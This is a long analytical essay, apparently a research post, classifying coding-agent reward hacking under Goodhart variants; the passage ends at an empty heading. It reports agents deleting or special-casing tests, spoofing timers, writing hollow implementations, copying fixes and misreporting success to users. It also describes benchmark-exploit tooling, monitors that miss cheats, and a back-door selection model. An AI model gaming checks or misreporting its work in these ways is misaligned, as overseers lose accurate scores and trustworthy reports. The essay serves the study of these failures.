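The disagreement is partly about which statistic to use. In the worked example with equal variances, each extra point of score corresponds to an average gain of half a point in the goal throughout the range, which supports the objection. But the correlation between score and goal falls from 0.71 over all attempts to about 0.38 among the top tenth by score. The score is therefore a much poorer guide for a developer who compares only the best attempts, as Manheim and Garrabrant's definition would suggest. The post mentions this loss of correlation but treats it as a technicality.

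In theory, selecting on noise can also make performance worse. Hu and Tang describe a loop in which every proposed change is slightly and equally harmful. Any change the loop accepts scored well by luck, so performance drifts down while every entry in the log shows a gain. They call this regressional Goodhart. It is consistent with the formula, because the winner is no worse than the average proposal, but the average proposal is worse than the version it replaces. The evidence for such harm is thin. Early runs on Banking77 showed a loss, but it did not recur in eight pre-registered runs. Those runs ended 0.6 points below their starting point, within the margin of error, while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points.

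The narrower definition has a practical advantage for judging agents because it treats regressional error as the baseline for detecting anything worse. If an agent selected on 16 questions, luck alone could explain a 15-point gap between the selection score and held-out accuracy. With 5,000 questions, luck could not produce that gap, so a developer should look for another cause.

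## Causal Goodhart: agents that edit tests and graders

Tests measure a program imperfectly, so luck can inflate its score. An agent that can edit its tests, or the software that runs them, can set the score itself without relying on luck.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases of causal Goodhart by where the optimizer intervenes:

- Shared cause: some third thing raises both the goal and the proxy, and the optimizer pushes that third thing as high as it will go. Suppose that students' scores on two tests are correlated, and a teacher trains general test-taking skills. Both scores may rise, but the differences that remain between students come from other things, so one score now predicts the other less well.
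- Intermediary: the goal affects the proxy through a step in between, and the optimizer sets that step directly. The proxy can then rise while the goal stays where it was.
- Metric manipulation: the optimizer sets the proxy and touches nothing else. A teacher who changes the grades does this. If the teacher changes only some of them, the grades still carry some information about what the students learned.

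Intervening on a shared cause can be harmless. A developer who tells an agent to run the whole test suite after every change will probably get better software as well as better scores. But if every attempt then passes, the scores no longer help the developer choose among attempts, and more intervention of the same kind achieves little. Tampering with tests belongs to the other two cases, in which the score can rise without the software improving.

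Manheim and Garrabrant point out that someone who holds a false belief about causes but only selects among existing options will make regressional or extremal Goodhart errors rather than causal ones.

### The sampling test

One can apply Garrabrant's test from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which asks whether the problem disappears under sampling, to the login page that accepts an empty password. Imagine a thousand repairs by programmers who could neither see nor change the tests. A developer runs the tests on all of them and keeps the ones that pass. Nearly all of these will reject empty passwords, because a programmer working blind has few other ways to pass. An agent with access to the tests has several:

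- It can delete the failing test. The test suite then passes and the login page is as insecure as before, which is metric manipulation.
- It can special-case the test's inputs. If the test tries to log in as "testuser" with an empty password, the agent can write code that turns away that one user and lets everyone else in. Normally a secure page leads to the right answer for testuser, and the right answer leads to a pass. The agent has supplied the answer without the security, so this is an intermediary intervention.
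- It can alter a timer. Suppose that the developer also requires a login to take less than 200 milliseconds, and the test reads the computer's clock. The agent can replace the clock function with one that always reports a short time. This is an intermediary intervention too, or metric manipulation if one regards the clock reading as the metric.

None of the thousand blind repairs could pass by deleting a test or changing its timer, and one would contain a special case for testuser only by an extraordinary coincidence. All three acts are therefore causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test, if the samples are blind repairs and not agent runs.

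Other classifications divide these cases differently. A 2019 post, *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, assigns tampering to the causal variant. The agent changes a variable that affects the reward but not the true objective, such as the reward function's settings or the human feedback used in training. The post's example is a game environment in which the agent should deliver diamonds but can change the reward function so that rocks count. The post treats specification gaming as extremal because the agent has left the situations for which the designer chose the reward. Under this classification, deleting a test is causal, but special-casing could be extremal because the test still does what its author programmed.

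The causal label seems to fit special-casing better than the extremal label does. A special-cased program scores no higher than a genuine repair, so its score isn't extreme. High scores still go with good repairs when nobody is aiming at the tests. The relationship fails because the agent read the tests and wrote code specifically to pass them.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives another coding example of the causal variant, in which a model asked to add tests writes ones that pass but skips the development work that normally makes passing tests a sign of good code. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, list reward hacking under the adversarial variant instead, and warn that such labels are "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" until there is evidence of the mechanism. For test tampering, that evidence is often easy to get because the edit appears in the agent's record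 of changes.

### Why one edit can be enough

To fix code honestly, an agent has to find one of the relatively few programs that pass every test, which may take a long search. If it instead edits the tests to accept anything, every program passes. A single edit can raise the score from zero to perfect, and much the same edit works on an easy task and on one the agent could never solve.

An audit of agent benchmarks shows how little effort the action can take. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to find ways of scoring well without doing the tasks. BenchJack first works out how a benchmark computes its scores, then looks for eight kinds of flaw, and finally writes and checks an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to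 a model under test.

The tool BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. Nine lines of code were enough to make SWE-bench Verified's tests report success. In all, BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark.

Two design flaws accounted for many of the exploits. Some benchmarks ran the grader in the same environment as the agent's work, so the agent's files could interfere with it. Others based scores on test output that the agent could alter. A few exploits used leaked answers instead, without tampering with the grader.

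These flaws were often hard to repair. When Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks, nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack then found new ones. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, for instance, patching could not separate them, so the benchmark needed a new design. On four benchmarks with better isolation, up to three rounds of patching brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

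BenchJack found these exploits because its makers told it to look for them. The audit measures how much opportunity agents have to tamper, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

### What Garrabrant and Manheim expected

In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal variant. He also believed that an AI acting in a suitable environment could easily avoid such errors. Most of the human examples he came up with, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded silly to him.

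Manheim took the problem more seriously, predicting in a 2018 post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, that causal mistakes would appear once developers fully deployed their systems, "not beforehand when tested in limited cases". He argued that in the systems of the time, people used their own understanding of cause and effect to choose which actions the machine could take, and that test environments were too simple and well specified for the problem to arise. He mentioned one possible exception, a secondhand story that OpenAI had given a learning system control of a web browser and a mouse, which led to odd problems and, as he recalled, crashed the entire system.

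Manheim's reasoning has held up better than his prediction. Some of the clearest cases of agents tampering with their graders come from researchers' tests, but these tests give agents far more freedom than the limited ones he had in mind.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In June 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. The report drew on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that METR found leading models such as OpenAI's o3 cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by replacing the time function to deceive the scoring software. This is a real instance of the timer case in the login example.

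Wang and colleagues cite METR as finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked their rewards in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that METR's cases come from particular tasks and setups and are not an estimate of how common the behaviour is among leading models.

Cheating is hard to count on an ordinary benchmark because a program that passes the tests may have done the task correctly. Zhong and colleagues addressed this by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in a single test. In the "conflicting" version, they added a check that contradicted an existing one, so the same call had to return two different answers.

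Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers threw out any altered test that the benchmark's own solution or an empty submission could still pass. That left 349 tasks in each version, and another 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. The researchers told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found an incorrect test, so any pass counted as cheating.

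GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. o3 passed 49% of the conflicting tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The models cheated much less on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off version.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four methods, which fit the causal cases as follows:

| What the agent did | Causal case | Do read-only tests prevent it? |
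|---|---|---|
| Edited the tests | Metric manipulation | Yes |
| Redefined "equal", so that wrong answers matched the expected ones | Intermediary | No |
| Recognized the test's inputs and returned the expected answers | Intermediary | No |
| Kept a record of earlier calls, so that the same input could get different answers | Intermediary | No |

Models cheated in different ways. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. Making the tests read-only therefore worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, and less well against models that often cheated through the program itself.

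Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. This is close to an experimental version of Garrabrant's sampling test. An agent that can neither see nor change the tests cannot act on them, so grading its work afterwards is pure selection, and the problem disappears as he predicted. The result also partly supports his belief that causal errors are easy to avoid, although agents with hidden tests also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks.

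The experiment also suggests that the cheating needed little search. Agents could normally submit several times and see which tests had failed. Across all the models, this raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks only from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating did not depend on repeated submissions. Making a model that already cheats in 54% of its runs cheat every time takes only ln(1/0.54), or about 0.6 nats, of further selection. That is less than a developer applies by discarding the worse half of a model's outputs. The figure excludes any optimization pressure from the model's training.

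Tampering still depends somewhat on the task, since models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a complicated task, even an agent looking for a shortcut may first have to spend time understanding the code.

No honest program can pass the tests, so the percentages describe only what agents do when the tests and the instructions conflict, which is uncommon in ordinary work. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser wording and 1% under the strictest. Giving agents the option to stop and call for a human reduced cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

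Some of the "cheats" may also have raised the score through tampering but still left a program that did what the written task asked. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 met an altered test that required two values to differ when they should have been the same. It reversed the test and added a comment explaining why. The agent had disobeyed an explicit instruction not to touch the tests, but its version appears to have been correct. The benchmark's rates therefore measure how often models pass by forbidden means more precisely than they measure harm to the goal, especially for models that mainly edit tests.

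### Test edits in everyday work

Evidence from ordinary use is less clear, because the tasks were not designed to make cheating obvious. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from the public dataset SWE-chat and the lab's own work. A language model judged each session against detailed written criteria for two kinds of behaviour. "Overselling" meant giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supported. "Monitor evasion" meant weakening a check on the work without the user's permission. Cases counted as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences.

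| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's own sessions, all cases | Transluce's own sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a failing test and noted the deletion in its reasoning. But in its summary to the user, it reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. The deletion raised the proxy without advancing the goal, and the summary hid this from the user.

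The study gives no separate rate for tampering with tests. Transluce counts deleting or loosening a test as monitor evasion, along with skipping a code review and merging changes without approval. The figures also do not represent coding agents in general. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break. Many other sessions had no check for an agent to evade.

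Even with a full transcript, the judge could not always tell tampering from legitimate work. Under Transluce's criteria, changing a faulty test counts as a repair if the test still separates good code from bad, and as gaming otherwise. Agents often claimed that the tests they left out involved unrelated files or older problems, but they seldom checked, so most of these cases remained ambiguous.

Most edits to tests are ordinary work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 1,259 fixes agents made to slow software. The agents changed at least one test file in 37% of them, but removing tests made up only 1% of the test changes that the researchers read closely. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected when the task calls for new tests. A search for tampering found no test that an agent had marked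 to skip, and no case in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed.

Developers can use that last comparison as a check by running the original tests on the agent's code. If the code fails those tests but passes the agent's edited versions, the edit may account for the whole score. The comparison would not catch code that includes a special case for testuser, because that code also passes the original tests.

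### Whether a deliberate edit is a causal mistake

An agent that deletes a failing test may not be mistaken about anything, though Manheim wrote in his 2018 post that causal Goodhart "is always a mistake of understanding". The agent in the Transluce session noted that the test was failing, then reported success. When GPT-5 redefined equality in *ImpossibleBench*, it added a comment that the value should equal any string to satisfy the tests. Models that stop cheating when they can call for a human also seem able to recognize that something is wrong with the task.

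In one *ImpossibleBench* task, the instructions were to make the program stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the program to prefer that setting. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Manheim's paper with Garrabrant allows for causal Goodhart without any misunderstanding, but it also attributes causal effects to mistaken understanding or a lack of foresight. The two positions can be reconciled if the mistake is the developer's. A developer who uses test results as a proxy assumes that the tests will pass only if the code improves. That assumption is wrong when an agent can edit the tests, whatever the agent understands.

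Manheim allowed for this kind of case in a reply to a reader of his post. He imagined a person who asks an AI for a glass of water without knowing about heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. The AI knows about both and serves them in equal amounts, with disastrous results. Its causal knowledge is better than the person's, and the harm occurs because the person did not know how to specify the request. Test editing fits this description fairly well, except that most developers would foresee the problem if they thought about it, and many explicitly forbid it.

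If the agent instead counts as a separate party responding to the developer's incentives, Manheim and Garrabrant would class the same edit as a cobra effect, which belongs to their adversarial variant. The mechanism is the same under either label, because they describe the standard cobra effect as causal Goodhart by metric manipulation.

Manheim's main reason for worry applies less well to test editing. He thought causal mistakes would be hard to prevent because cause and effect are hard to work out in a complex system, and the damage may become visible only after a long delay. A test suite is a simple system by comparison, and its developer knows what makes it pass. One reader of his post suggested requiring an AI to explain how its plan would raise the proxy. A person could then reject a plan to hack an online happiness questionnaire to raise people's scores, even without understanding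 how the hack worked. Manheim objected that people often do not understand the domain well enough to judge such explanations. His objection applies less to edits to a test file, which people usually understand well enough to judge.

The other methods are harder to spot. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review transcripts of successful cheats. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the programming puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench projects. Opus 4.1's appeal to backward compatibility was one of the explanations a monitor accepted.

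## Copied answers, planted shortcuts and hollow solutions

An agent can also pass unaltered tests without doing the work they are meant to check. It may copy someone else's solution, exploit a quirk in its data, or write a program that produces the expected outputs and does nothing else. These acts are harder to classify than test editing, partly because their classification depends on what the developer wanted.

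### Copying the answer

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that open-source projects have already fixed. The agent gets the project's files as they were just before the fix and has to repair the bug itself. The official fix is therefore usually on the internet, and sometimes also in the version history that Git stores with the code.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents look for the fix even when there is none to find. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models solved only some of the time, and ran each model three times on each task. The agents had no network access and could read files but not change them. Gui had removed every later version of the code from the Git history.

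Nearly all of the models searched anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. In the mildest cases, they looked through the project's branches for later versions. In more serious cases, they went through Git's raw storage for deleted versions, and in the most serious, they searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched all of these places and tried the network, which was blocked, before settling for its own plan.

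The models searched mostly on the harder tasks, which Gui identified by how much results varied between runs. No model searched when asked to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice, but seven of eight did on a difficult LLVM bug. Gui ran a ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a baseline and counted no attempts. Its only flagged command inspected installed packages during a task about a broken build, and Gui considered this ordinary engineering. Some of the other models' flagged commands may also have been ordinary engineering, since listing installed libraries is enough to put a command in the most serious tier.

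Gui concludes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. That would explain why they search where searching never helps, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it cannot confirm this.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, studied agents that could reach the answer. They ran three models with freely downloadable weights on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each. A panel of three language models judged whether each agent had tried to obtain an existing solution and whether this had helped. With network access and standard instructions, agents tried to obtain one in 61% to 90% of runs.

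Ludwig and colleagues then added an instruction to write an original solution. In it, they listed forbidden sources and warned that they would discard any solution that drew on them. Attempts fell to between 10% and 14% of runs. The table gives the results with network access.

| Model | Solved, standard instructions | Solved with help from an existing solution | Solved when told to be original |
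|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 35.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 63.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 72.1% | 76.9% |

Existing solutions helped Qwen in 72% of its runs, but its score fell by only 13 points when it had to work independently. Much of the copying must therefore have been on tasks it could have solved anyway. Blocking the network under the standard instructions gave similar scores, between 71% and 77%.

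The drop in attempts may be somewhat smaller than the panel reported. When human reviewers checked 100 of Qwen's runs under the originality instruction with network access, they found attempts in 33, while the panel found them in 21.

### A working fix or a measure of skill

If the goal is a working fix, a copied patch usually achieves it, because the project's maintainers accepted that patch. The proxy and the goal then match, so there is no Goodhart effect to classify. A developer whose bug already had a published fix would probably want the agent to find it.

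If the developer wanted to measure skill, looked-up answers defeat that goal. Suppose a company uses benchmark scores to choose an agent for its private code, where nobody has fixed the bugs yet, so there are no fixes to look up. A score that depends on looked-up answers will mislead the company.

Some tests can only serve to measure skill. One is Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver has to extract a secret string from a vulnerable system. The string has no other use, unlike a software patch, which can repair someone's software even if it was copied. NIST, the US standards institute, found agents searching the web for published walkthroughs, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solved some puzzles this way.

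When skill is the goal, copying fits the intermediary case of causal Goodhart. Normally skill produces a correct patch, which then passes the tests, but an agent that copies gets the patch from somewhere else. The problem also largely disappears under Garrabrant's sampling test, because among agents that cannot reach the answer, those that pass more tests are generally more skilled.

The exception is an agent that remembers the answer from its training. Gui counts recall as honest work, since the knowledge was in the model before the run began. Ludwig and colleagues count it as an exploit if the agent acts on it. When the network was blocked and agents had standard instructions, their panel judged that recalled code had helped in 23% to 34% of runs. This is hard to judge. When human reviewers checked Qwen's runs under those conditions, they agreed with the panel only 70% of the time on whether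 an exploit had succeeded.

For a company with private code, a benchmark score that comes from recall is as misleading as one that comes from copying. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* warns that benchmark results may overstate models' real abilities for this kind of reason. Unlike copying, recall doesn't require the agent to look anything up during the run. A developer who compares several models and keeps the top scorer is selecting partly for skill and partly for memory of these particular bugs. This is regressional Goodhart, although the error isn't random, because a model keeps the same advantage every time it is tested on the same tasks. Only new tasks will remove that advantage.

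### What counts as the agent's own ability

A chess experiment shows how much can depend on the wording of the goal. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra plays against a strong chess program. According to the prompt, the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

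Hoang then linked the word "ability" to a short file that defined ability as working things out through one's own knowledge and reasoning. The file did not forbid engines. Astra opened the file at the start of each of five games, never used the engine, and lost all five.

A much smaller change worked nearly as well. When the prompt described a test of the model's "own reasoning" instead of its "ability", Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. Hoang chose this wording after trying 41 versions three times each, but the ten games were new, so they tested the choice fairly. When the prompt instead defined ability as "Your own knowledge", Astra used the engine in three games out of ten.

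Hoang argues that failing to infer an unwritten rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the original test could not be used to distinguish the two. A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that users cannot try every phrasing to see which one works. To rely on an AI, they have to know beforehand that it will do what they intend.

Hoang's result weakens the case that Astra was knowingly cheating, but 19 wins by Stockfish are still weak evidence of how well Astra plays chess. Using the engine was fine if the evaluator would have been happy with any system that wins. But if the evaluator wanted to measure Astra's own play, it was causal Goodhart, whether or not Astra understood that.

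### Shortcuts planted in the data

Shortcuts can also be in the data that an agent is modelling. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three artificial machine-learning tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on a hidden one. As in autoresearch, the agent repeatedly edits a program and scores it on the public set.

In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a customer, and the agent has to predict a number:

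target = part predictable from the features + the customer's own offset + noise.

These parts account for about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance. Every customer in the public test set also has four rows in the training data. A model that doesn't exploit this overlap can learn only the first part, so it leaves at least 60% of the variance unexplained. A program that averages the customer's four known targets also captures the offset, and leaves only about 25% unexplained. The hidden set contains new customers, who have no rows in the training data.

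In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of each public test row, with exactly the same target. In the third, each label is set by a coin flip, so without cheating, an agent can beat 50% only by luck.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents about 180 times each and had two language models judge the final programs. On average, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. By task, the rate was 82.5% on the customer task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

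In half the runs, the prompt included a rule that a better score did not count if it seemed to depend on leakage, duplication, overlapping entities or similar shortcuts. The rule lowered the hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, by 24 points, while four of the seven models showed no significant change.

In the runs without that rule, the agents arguably did nothing wrong. They were told to get the lowest error, and using a returning customer's history is good practice if the finished model will serve the same customers. This defense is much weaker for the runs with the rule, because the rule named this shortcut. More than half of those runs still ended in a program that the judges classed as hacking.

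The rates also depend on the shortcut offered. When the same researchers ran the original autoresearch program with five agents, they saw no clear cheating, even after they added pressure to succeed or set unattainable targets.

These shortcuts give a different result under the sampling test. Suppose a developer tries a dozen standard algorithms on the customer data and keeps the one with the best public score. The winner will probably be one that recognizes repeat customers, for example by copying the targets of the most similar known rows. This can happen even if the developer only selects among algorithms and nobody aims at the test set, so the problem isn't causal Goodhart.

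Whether this is regressional or extremal Goodhart depends on how the winning program performs on new customers. If it adds customer averages to a sound model of the features, it will lose the benefit of the averages but may still predict as well as a program that uses only the features. Its score was only inflated, as in the regressional variant. If it relies entirely on looking customers up, it will do worse than the program that uses only the features, so choosing the higher score gives a worse result, as in the extremal variant.

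The published comparison does not separate these cases. On the two number-prediction tasks, the median gap in error between the public and hidden sets was 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for the rest, but either kind of program would produce the larger gap. To tell them apart, one would have to compare hacked and honest programs on the hidden data alone.

In 59% of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, the agent identified the shortcut in its own text or questioned whether the method was valid. This awareness matters for deciding whether the agent disobeyed, but the program would fail in the same way if a developer had picked it from a list without understanding it.

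The coin-flip task can produce both regressional and causal Goodhart. At the smallest size, the public set has 20 rows, so luck alone shifts a guess's accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The best of 30 random guesses will score about 73%, which is pure regressional Goodhart. With 20,000 public rows, the best of 30 would score only about 50.7%. An agent that instead writes the public answers into its program is intervening, so its score is causal Goodhart. The judges' instructions counted both as reward hacking, since they included ordinary optimization that ends up targeting a flawed proxy. This may be one reason the two judges agreed least on this task, where one found hacking in 12% of runs and the other in 21%.

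The distinction might also help explain why instructions worked much better against copying than against planted shortcuts. Downloading a fix or opening a chess engine is a separate act, which an agent can leave out. Avoiding the customer shortcut requires noticing that a good-looking model depends on it and accepting a worse score. But the experiments used different models and wording, so this comparison is only suggestive. Disobedience also played a part. The validity rule made agents more likely to admit that a method was invalid, even in runs where they submitted it anyway.

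### Hollow solutions and padded metrics

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Developers use it as a proxy for how thoroughly the tests check the program. An agent asked to raise the coverage of a login page could write a test that tries every kind of password but never checks whether the page lets the user in. Coverage might reach 100%, yet the test would pass even if the page accepted every password.

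A hollow implementation is a program that contains just enough to satisfy the grader, with no working logic behind it. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published the largest collection of these programs in *Terminal Wrench*. They looked for weak graders among 1,860 tasks that agents do through a computer's command line, and confirmed 331 tasks that agents could pass without solving them as intended. Of the 3,632 successful exploits they published from three models, 2,243 were hollow implementations.

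The agents produced these exploits because the researchers had told them to look for ways around the grader, so the numbers show what is possible on these tasks, not how often agents do it in normal use. Even with that instruction, agents solved the task properly in 1,216 runs, 1,027 of which were by Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Iván Belenky, Joaquín Itria and Steven Johns assign four of the collection's eleven categories to Goodhart variants. The categories overlap, so one run can belong to several.

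| Category | What the agent does | Runs | Variant assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Passes the tests without any real logic | 2,243 | Extremal |
| Output spoofing | Makes up the expected output instead of computing it | 1,071 | Extremal |
| Constraint loophole | Follows the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | Causal |
| Structural extraction | Reads the grader's code or the answer key | 529 | Adversarial |

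Belenky and colleagues consider hollow implementations extremal because these satisfy the grader "to the point of pathology".

The post *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, offers a stronger argument for that label. It classifies specification gaming as extremal, along with cases where the proxy ignores something people care about, such as a vase in a robot's path. In those cases, many outcomes share the top score, and most of them are bad.

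A test suite has this weakness because it checks only part of what a program should do. A hollow program, which passes the tests without solving the task, can get the same top score as a real solution, so an optimizer that selects only on score does not favor the real one.

But the chance of selecting a hollow program depends on where the programs come from. Most of the short programs that pass a small set of tests may well be hollow, but hardly any of the passing programs that people wrote without seeing the tests are, which is why developers trust tests in the first place. If selecting from those human programs is safe, the failure must come from writing programs for the tests, which makes it causal.

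Like a special-cased program, a hollow one scores no higher than a genuine solution, and an agent may need only one attempt to produce it. Causal Goodhart seems clearly the better description of the runs in Terminal Wrench, because the agents were deliberately targeting the grader. The extremal label would suit a hollow program found by a long blind search in which nothing was aimed at the tests.

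Coverage can fail in either way. A team that already tests the important parts of its program and then pushes coverage from 80% to 100% may spend its time on trivial lines and neglect better tests, so that the last 20 points do harm. This failure is extremal, and it can happen to an honest team. Tests that check nothing, however, are as worthless at 30% coverage as at 100%, so there is no threshold. Belenky and colleagues label padded coverage extremal, but they label it causal when a model writes unit tests that pass without the development work behind them. An agent that writes empty tests could fit both labels.

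### Criticism of the categories

Such disagreements arise partly from how the taxonomy defines its variants. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that the regressional and extremal variants are statistical descriptions, while the adversarial one describes an agent with aims. It is hard to prove that categories defined in such different terms don't overlap, or that they cover every case. The post also calls the adversarial category extremely broad. One of its tentative suggestions is to separate out cases where deceiving the person in charge is easier than achieving the goal.

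In a reply to the post, Manheim agreed that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes why a failure happened, and one of the other labels can still describe how it happened.

This would help with structural extraction. Belenky and colleagues call it adversarial because the agent actively exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal, but by that definition nearly every deliberate exploit in the collection would be adversarial, including the hollow implementations. An agent that reads an answer key and returns the answers does much the same thing as one that copies a fix, so the mechanism is causal whatever the agent's motive.

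Krakovna and Kumar classify an error as regressional when even the best available proxy falls short of the goal, and as extremal when the designer picked a worse proxy than necessary. They were unsure about this distinction, because a badly chosen type of proxy could also fail systematically at its extremes. They could not place the adversarial form in their classification, because an adversary can exploit any of the other gaps.

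*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, replaces the four variants with three kinds of mistake about cause and effect. A person can be wrong about which things influence which (structure), the shape of an influence (function), or the random part (randomness). Causal Goodhart is a mistake about structure, and extremal Goodhart is a special case of a mistake about function.

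A developer who trusts the tests assumes a simple causal diagram in which working code leads to passing tests. Explaining a hollow program requires another arrow, from the agent's knowledge of the tests directly to the test result. Leaving out that arrow is a structural mistake, so the causal label fits. The team that pushed coverage to 100% had the right arrows but assumed that more coverage would always help, which is a mistake about the shape of the relationship.

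The scheme still leaves some overlap. In it, regressional Goodhart is the case where an action affects the proxy directly as well as through the goal. An agent that makes a real but partial repair and deletes the one test that still fails would match that description, even though deleting the test is plainly an intervention on the proxy.

### Questions for classifying an act

Most of these disputes become manageable if one asks about the goal before the mechanism, and the mechanism before the motive:

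1. What did the person want, and did they get it? A copied patch that repairs the software is a success if they wanted a repair, and a failure if they wanted to know how skilled the agent is.
2. Would the failure still occur if someone only picked the highest scorers from work that nobody had aimed at the grader? If not, it is causal. The answer should say whose work this is, since programs by people who never saw the tests may give a different result from a model's own attempts.
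3. If selection alone is enough, does a higher score still mean a better result on average? If it does, the failure is regressional. If results get worse beyond some score, it is extremal.
4. Did the agent have aims of its own, and did it use the measure to serve them? If so, the act is also adversarial, and the answers to questions 2 and 3 still describe how it worked.

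## Adversarial Goodhart: whether the agent counts as an opponent

A deleted test looks the same in the record of changes whatever led the agent to delete it. An agent that deleted the test because it wanted its own code to be used would be an opponent in the ordinary sense, but Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant also covers an agent that has only learned that passing tests is rewarded.

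### Where the conflicting aim comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator, who selects by a metric, and an agent, who acts independently. For coding agents, the developer is the regulator. The adversarial variant has two families, which differ in where the agent's conflicting goal comes from.

In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a goal that the developer does not know about or takes too lightly. It knows which metric the developer will use, and it acts so that the developer's later choice serves that goal. The simplest model of this has two equations:

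developer's metric = developer's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

X is whatever raises the developer's score without serving the developer's goal. Suppose a language model grades repairs to the login page and gives too much credit for neat comments. X is then +1 for a neatly commented repair and −1 for an untidy one. The agent's goal is +1 for a repair with a back door and −1 for a repair without one. Half of all repairs are neat, and one in ten has a back door, at the same rate among neat and untidy repairs.

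The agent now discards every repair for which the product is −1, both the neat ones without a back door and the untidy ones with one. This removes half of the repairs, which takes only 0.69 nats of selection. One in ten of the remaining repairs still has a back door, so an inspector who counted back doors in a random sample would notice no change. But every remaining neat repair has a back door, and among equally good repairs the neat ones score highest.

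Manheim and Garrabrant name this model after Campbell's law, Donald Campbell's observation that a social indicator becomes more prone to corruption as people rely on it more to make decisions.

In a cobra effect, the developer creates the conflicting aim by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to collect it. The model is

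agent's new goal = agent's old goal + developer's metric.

In the normal version, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the developer had ignored or assumed to be constant, such as the contents of a test file. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects among its outputs, for example by writing twenty programs and submitting the one with the best visible score. This selection worsens regressional error or causes the extremal variant.

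### How training on tests fits the cobra model

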